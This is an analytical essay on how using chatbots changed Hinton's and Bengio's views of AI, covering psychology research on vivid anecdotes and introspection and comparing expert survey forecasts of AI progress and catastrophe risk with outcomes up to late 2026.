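In 1975 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida told students about a study in which participants heard what seemed to be an epileptic seizure in a nearby room. Most of them never helped, or helped only after a long delay. Knowing this did not change students' predictions about whether a particular participant would help quickly, according to *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983). But when students learned about two nice people who had not helped, they concluded that helping must be harder than they had thought.

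Bengio may have reacted similarly. Published results had shown in general terms that language models were improving, but he changed his mind only after trying two particular systems.

### A few cases against many

Borgida and Nisbett tried a more practical version in 1977 with students choosing psychology courses. Some read average ratings from many people who had taken each course. Others heard a few of those people comment in person. The comments influenced students' choices more than the ratings did.

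That may have been partly sensible. Someone who has taken a course can say that the lectures are dull but the essays are worthwhile, which an average rating leaves out. Listeners can also judge whether the speaker's tastes are like their own.

People's reactions to a case are harder to defend when they know it is unusual. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett gave people a story about a woman on welfare. The researchers told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group nothing about how typical she was, according to *Biased sampling*, a page on the website Changing Minds. The story shifted readers' opinions of welfare recipients in general, even when they knew she was atypical.

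Another experiment described by Nisbett and Krantz's team resembles Hinton's joke test. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to predict a student's average grade from a single test score. Participants didn't think a sense of humour revealed much about grades, but if the student had done better than 90% of people on a humour test, they predicted a grade well above average. They predicted about the same grade when the test measured mental concentration.

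A humour score at the 90th percentile is about 1.28 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between humour and grades is only 0.1, the best prediction is a grade about 0.13 standard deviations above average (0.1 × 1.28), which is roughly the 55th percentile. Predicting a grade at the 90th percentile ignores how weak the correlation is. Someone who sees a language model explain a joke very well and expects it to be just as good at everything else makes the same mistake, unless explaining jokes is a much better guide to general ability than a sense of humour is to grades. Hinton thought it was, because he believed explaining a joke required real understanding.

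### Does vividness itself persuade people?

A story is more vivid than a statistic, but it usually also contains different information. To test vividness separately, researchers can give everyone the same information but make one version more concrete or add a picture to it.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola quote this conclusion in their 2016 meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, which statistically combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found a modest effect. The figures below give the difference between the vivid and non-vivid groups in standard deviations.

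| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| All with usable data | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Without small experiments | 0.22 | 0.32 |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 gives a randomly chosen person who received the vivid message about a 59% chance of being more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who received the other message. The chance is about 55% with an effect of 0.17 and 50% with no effect.

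Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which probably removed some of the weakest effects. They thought journals' preference for positive results was unlikely to have distorted their findings, but their test for this came close to detecting a problem.

Freling et al. (2014), by contrast, describe a substantial body of research in which anecdotes often overwhelm statistics. They cite Taylor and Thompson's review in support, which seems strange given what it concluded about vividness. But a story can influence people more than a statistic for reasons other than vividness. For example, it may suggest a cause or be easier to apply to the next case. In the meta-analysis, testimonials had larger effects on intentions than other kinds of vivid material, while merely replacing abstract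 material with concrete material had smaller effects. This gives the explanation some support, but only five experiments on intentions used testimonials.

Vividness can also have opposite effects on different people. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), Kisielius and Sternthal note that vividness often makes no difference to attitudes but sometimes makes them more or less favourable. They propose that a vivid message affects which other information comes to mind, and that the result depends on whether that information is favourable. This could help explain why similar chatbots affected Bengio and LeCun so differently. An impressive answer might have reminded Bengio of Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals, and LeCun of the knowledge that toddlers have and chatbots lack.

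These experiments suggest that Bengio's views would have changed only slightly if ChatGPT had merely given him the same information in a more striking form. His estimates, taken literally, imply a huge change. This is some evidence that he learned something new to him or realized what old information implied. However, most of the experiments tested messages such as advertisements and health warnings, while Bengio used ChatGPT for months, and repeated exposure might have had a larger effect.

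### Learning the odds from experience

Parents who look up a common childhood vaccine can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children may know the same figure, but also has years of experience and about an 87% chance of never having seen such a seizure.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use the vaccine example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* and test whether people treat odds differently when they learn them through experience. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, then chose one gamble to play for real money.

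One choice was between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 88% of those who had sampled. Another choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. This time, 64% of the students who read the odds chose the bigger, rarer prize, compared with 12% of those who had sampled.

The students who read the odds behaved as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled behaved as if rare outcomes were less likely. One reason is that the samplers typically stopped after about seven presses of each button. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven tries. Across the six problems, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicted.

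They also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses an objection by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, who attribute the difference to sampling error. They argue that the students may have reasoned well from what they saw, but that it was an unrepresentative sample. Psychologists care about the distinction because it determines whether they need a new theory of choice. Someone relying on a few conversations with a chatbot faces a similar practical problem under either explanation.

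These results suggest that thousands of harmless conversations with chatbots should, if anything, make a rare catastrophe feel less likely than it is. Hinton and Bengio were reacting instead to chatbots that often did well at tasks the two men had expected them to struggle with.

Experience may do more to explain why Bengio was calm before 2023, since he had spent years working with much weaker networks. Someone relying on that experience could easily have underestimated the chance of a machine that could reason. Two recent systems might then have influenced his judgment more than decades of older ones. Giving recent cases that much weight would be a mistake in a gamble with fixed odds, but it makes sense with AI, because a network from 2005 is weak evidence of what one can do in 2023.

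### Students and experts

Most participants in these experiments were lay people, not experts judging their own field. About 81% of the experiments in the vividness meta-analysis used students. Someone who has spent 40 years building neural networks has far more background knowledge to weigh against one striking example.

Experts may also be better at reasoning about samples. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which hospital would have more days when at least 60% of the babies were boys, one with 15 births a day or one with 45. Most people thought there would be no difference. If boys and girls are equally likely, this would happen on about 30% of days at the smaller hospital and about 12% at the larger one. Nisbett and colleagues found that training in statistics makes people reason statistically about everyday problems more often and more skillfully.

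But they also found that people are more likely to reason this way when they can see how the sample arose and how chance affected it. Each birth is clearly one trial, but it is much less obvious what counts as a trial when somebody chats with a language model for an hour, following up the interesting answers and dropping the dull ones. A researcher might form a private opinion from six chosen examples even if they would never publish a result based on them.

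A 1993 study of doctors, cited by Hertwig and colleagues, provides some evidence about experts. It found that doctors properly use base rates, such as how common a disease is, when they have learned them from their own patients, but not when they receive the same kind of information as numbers. If AI researchers are similar, Bengio could have read the trend data correctly and still needed to use the systems before giving those data the weight they deserved. Using the systems would then have improved his judgment even if it added few new facts.

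### Which comes first, the belief or the experience?

What people already believe can affect the experiences that might change their minds. Someone who expects a chatbot to be stupid may look for its mistakes and remember them, while someone who expects it to be clever may ask questions it handles well and overlook its errors.

That could explain LeCun's reaction and Bengio's early search for ChatGPT's failures. But Bengio then changed his mind in the opposite direction from his expectations, so his earlier belief can't explain the change. A user who doubts a first impression can also test it by asking the system another question.

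To test directly whether chatbots change people's views of AI risk, researchers could ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, give a random half of them a chatbot they had never used, and then ask everyone again. Comparing users with non-users is not enough, because people's views about AI may affect whether they use it. Researchers would also need to measure beliefs about capability, timelines and danger separately. They can't run this experiment on Hinton or Bengio, who have already used chatbots.

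### Can people tell why they changed their minds?

Much of the evidence about Hinton and Bengio comes from their own explanations. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know what caused their opinions and give a plausible guess instead.

In one of their experiments, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

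Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier on sudden insight. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help them. All of them said that this earlier hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

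Hinton could similarly be right that he thought about jokes and digital copying beforehand, but wrong about how much each contributed to his alarm. He might also have left out an important influence, such as a conversation with a worried colleague, because it didn't seem like a respectable reason.

People sometimes give the right reason without having special insight into their own minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had students read a job applicant's file and judge her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The files varied in five ways, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students were very accurate about which details had affected their judgment of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between the effects they reported and the real ones. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations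 were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

People who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect them were about as accurate as the students on every judgment. This suggests that both groups relied on common sense about what influences opinions. Someone asked to guess why an AI researcher became alarmed in early 2023 would probably say ChatGPT. Bengio's explanation may well be correct, but its plausibility isn't evidence that he observed his own reasoning. Hinton's argument about copying is a less obvious guess, which makes it a little more likely to reflect his actual reasoning.

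### Criticism of Nisbett and Wilson

Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. They also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that students had some access to their own reasoning.

The stockings experiment is open to other interpretations too. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) suggests that the position of a pair might make it look brighter to some people. They would then be right that they chose it for its brightness, even though it wasn't actually brighter. Others might take the question as a request to justify their choice rather than explain what caused it.

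Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can be quite good at explaining their choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine features listed for each option. They then said how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared this with the weights that best fitted their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were more accurate than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy, so they weren't relying on common sense alone. They also did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

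They were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had weighed all of them or used a shortcut. Hinton may likewise be better at naming the considerations that mattered to him than at explaining how they combined to alarm him.

The participants' task was also much easier than explaining a change of mind about AI. They had just made 100 similar choices and were given a list of possible reasons. Hinton and Bengio each changed their minds once, over weeks or months, and had no such list.

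### Interviews months later

Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was perhaps the main cause of mistaken explanations. Over time, people forget what influenced them or fill in influences that were never there, so Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped. By that standard, Hinton's interviews in May 2023 and Bengio's essay that August are better evidence of why they became worried than anything either man said in 2026. Hinton's later retellings drop some reasons and keep others, as we would expect even if he were completely honest.

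People can also misremember what they used to believe. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students gave their views on busing, the policy of taking children to schools in other areas to integrate them racially. A week or two later, they discussed it in groups of three who all agreed, joined by a student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinion and warned them that the answer would be checked. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) describes other research in which people fail to notice that an outcome does not match their intended choice.

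If Hinton and Bengio made the same mistake as the students, they would remember being more worried before 2023 than they were, and so understate how much their views had changed. But both describe a large change. Bengio's remark in 2026 that he had known about the risk for more than a decade might partly reflect this kind of memory error, though he had certainly encountered Russell's argument by 2019.

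People are usually more reliable about what they think and feel than about why. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (2021) points out that Nisbett and Wilson also made this distinction. So we have good reason to believe Hinton when he says that PaLM's explanations of jokes shocked him, but less reason to be sure that the shock contributed to his fear. Records from the time, such as his January 2023 interview, can help show when he became alarmed, but not why.

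## Expert surveys before and after ChatGPT, and how the forecasts have fared

Surveys record what people believe at the time, so they don't depend on memory as Hinton's and Bengio's accounts of their changes of mind do. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions a few months before ChatGPT came out and again about a year after. The two surveys provide a rough natural experiment on how the release affected researchers' views.

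AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022 and covered people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. About 700 took part, by AI Impacts' later count. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in six conferences and journals. They offered participants $50 and described the survey vaguely, so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about AI. About 15% of those they reached replied.

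| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of the same | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability that AI advances cause human extinction or something similar | 5% | 5% |
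| Median probability that people's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 10% |

The first date in the table moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, although GPT-3, the first scaling laws for language models and PaLM all appeared in that period. Over the next 14 months it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

A forecast date should stay the same if progress is about as fast as people expected, so a stable date doesn't show that researchers ignored six years of published progress until they tried a chatbot. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and found that, overall, the experts' predictions had been "just right". Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which suggests that expectations were less accurate by mid-2022.

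### How solid is the 13-year shift?

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the questions about tasks and occupations describe almost the same event. Yet the combined forecasts in 2023 were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The wording of the question also mattered. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away when they asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named future years and asked for probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

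So 2047 is a poor guide to when such machines will arrive. The shift is more trustworthy than the date because AI Impacts asked the question in the same ways both times, so a bias that affects both years should largely cancel out. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

The two surveys reached different people, which could have changed the forecast date. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people 11 years sooner than everyone else did. But even if their share had grown by 20 percentage points, that would account for only about two years of the difference between the surveys. People in the 2023 survey who had published at NeurIPS or ICML also gave much the same answers as the rest.

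### Researchers' dates moved but their fear didn't

AI researchers shortened their timelines, as Hinton and Bengio had, without becoming more afraid of extinction. The median can hide a change because people tend to give round numbers, but the averages barely moved either. The average answer to the first extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people had answered it in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a change of three or four points, but probably not a doubling. On a separate question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

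The exact percentages are not very reliable. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than the whole category, but its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent.

Respondents could shorten their timelines without changing their extinction estimates, because neither question had a deadline. Someone who was already sure that people would eventually build superhuman AI has no reason to raise their estimate of the total risk just because it is coming sooner, unless the extra years would have made it safer. Bengio's alarm depended more on the date, because he had been counting on decades of benefits first.

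Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals. Some 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Bengio held a similar position in 2019, when he accepted the argument and carried on with his research.

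Opinion may have changed since then. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. In a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If researchers did become more worried, much of the change came years after most of them could first have tried a chatbot.

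### What the surveys can't separate

Between the two surveys, researchers could use ChatGPT and GPT-4, read new test results, follow heavy press coverage, and hear Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe. Most were probably exposed to all of these, and AI Impacts had no comparison group of researchers who had missed one of them.

The warnings are the least likely main cause of the shift in dates, because they were mostly about danger, and respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction hardly changed. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But Hinton and Bengio had also publicised their shorter timelines, which colleagues could have adopted without sharing their fears. Bengio is among the participants who agreed to be named, so he may have influenced other respondents'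 answers as well as giving his own.

For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. We might expect larger changes if researchers had been carefully working through new results. Most tasks were less than ten years away, which left less room for change, but the task forecasts also changed less in proportion. One year is a tenth of a ten-year wait, while the 13-year drop in the overall forecast was about a third of a 37-year wait. This looks more like a change in researchers' general impression of AI than a reassessment of each ability. Using chatbots could have caused that change, but so could a year of news coverage.

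### Sceptics and worriers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument alone could bring people to agree. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and included experts on various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. They had incentives to predict well and to write reasons that improved other people's predictions. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

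After four months, the median expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, still about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for a longer discussion, published in March 2024. Neither the sceptics nor the worriers changed their views much, even with access to GPT-4.

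By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
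| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the less worried group underestimated it more. For each of the four results, the experts gave what happened two to four times the probability that the less worried group did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would exaggerate the evidence, because all four results came from the same burst of progress.

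Over all 38 questions with known answers, including some about climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Tournament participants' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show that worriers are better forecasters.

### Asking the same people again

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts roughly once a month. Unlike AI Impacts, it can survey the same people again. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the experts' expectations in the summer of 2025 with those in April and May 2026, using a ten-point scale for how much a technology changes society, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

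Experts raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Participants had been able to use chatbots for years by 2025, so trying one for the first time can't explain the changes.

The panel had reason to move its forecasts further. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In the panel's survey on AI research, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's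 GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the set of problems changes over time.

### The record to late 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

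| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | Researchers in 2023: about 2050. Researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| What will AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026? | Todd in 2025: 32% | 94% by September |
| What annual revenue will OpenAI and Anthropic together be earning by the end of 2026? | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
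| How long a software task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | Panel experts in spring 2026: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The length of a software task here means how long it would take a human expert. The mathematics problem was Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard questions with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Bengio had once expected something similar to hold back deliberate reasoning.

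Forecasters with short timelines did better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and about 20 points too low for a hacking test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes these forecasters as having fairly aggressive timelines and says they overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

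AI's effects on the economy have been closer to what most people expected. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right not to predict large effects on output or employment by now.

### Scoring Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 both men predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. It is too early to judge that forecast. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, their range will have started too late. Bengio was 90% confident in his range, so if the remaining 10% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave only about a 5% chance of arrival before 2028.

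Hinton's and Bengio's new ranges look better than their old ones, which were about 50 years for Hinton and 20 to 100 for Bengio. AI is more likely to be solving famous mathematical problems three years later if human-level AI is 5 to 20 years away than if it is 50 or more, but such results would also fit LeCun's view that mathematics is a special case.

The panel's experts still expect artificial general intelligence to take longer. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. The definition required AI to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Combining these figures gives an overall chance of about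 20% by 2039 and perhaps 27% by 2043.

Bengio had given human-level AI about a 95% chance by 2043. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier, but it also requires a majority of experts to agree, which could delay it. The panel's forecasts also predate the mathematics results of that autumn. Even so, 95% is hard to justify when so many informed people remained so far below it, though Bengio was probably right to shorten his timeline.

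### Did using chatbots make people better forecasters?

Hinton and Bengio did not publish forecasts for the benchmarks in these contests, so we can't compare their scores with anybody else's. Using chatbots clearly wasn't enough to make forecasts accurate. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been able to use ChatGPT for two years, but their median estimate for a famous mathematics problem was still about 28 years too late.

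People who extended trends have a better record, provided they chose the right trend. Todd says he went wrong in early 2025 partly because progress had sped up the year before and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend would have been right. He also forgot that under exponential growth, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

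AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumed very fast progress. According to Todd, events have since moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Its authors rely heavily on measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

The persuasion tournament's results also seem to support extending trends, since individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that did so. But they also did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, which would have been hopeless for forecasting AI. Both rules scored better because some questions were about slow-moving subjects or unlikely events that didn't happen.

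People who remained unimpressed made worse predictions, at least about mathematics. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". LeCun's predictions are harder to assess because his doubts are mainly about the physical world, which few of these forecasts cover.

Using chatbots seems to have moved Hinton and Bengio's views in the right direction, but Gwern and others had already reached short timelines, or at least a strong belief in scaling, by following the trends. Using chatbots probably made Hinton and Bengio better forecasters than before, but not better than careful readers of the published results.

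### Being right about capability

Good forecasts of what AI can do don't settle most of the argument about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The paper described one world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

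| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If someone accepts these figures and thinks the two worlds equally likely, their estimate for 2100 is 6%. Learning for certain that progress will be rapid would raise it to 10%. They would then know everything the question specifies about AI in 2030 and still think a catastrophe on this scale probably won't happen.

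Others who see similar progress are far more worried. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That is five times the panel's highest figure, which was for a less severe event. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This disagreement is largely about whether people can control AI, so another accurate benchmark forecast won't resolve it.

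The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that Hinton and Bengio were wrong, either. By the panel's estimates, there is a 99% chance of reaching 2030 without one if progress is rapid, and a 99.92% chance if it is slow. Reaching 2030 safely would therefore be almost no evidence about which of these scenarios we were in, or about the more dangerous decades that follow.

### Right for the wrong reason

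We should judge Hinton's and Bengio's 2023 reasoning by whether AI has since improved in the ways that reasoning implied. Rapid progress alone doesn't show that they reasoned well, because someone who shortened their timeline for a bad reason would look just as prescient today.

Todd names four sources of recent progress: training on more text, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results), letting models work for longer before they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. This list fits fairly well with Bengio's reasoning, which allowed for new methods as well as larger networks, and less well with the idea that size alone would be enough.

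Hinton's argument about copying is harder to credit with the forecast, because nobody can work out a date from it.

Hinton had been impressed by a neural network before, and had predicted rapid change then too. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. He was right that networks would become good at reading scans, but radiologists also do other work.
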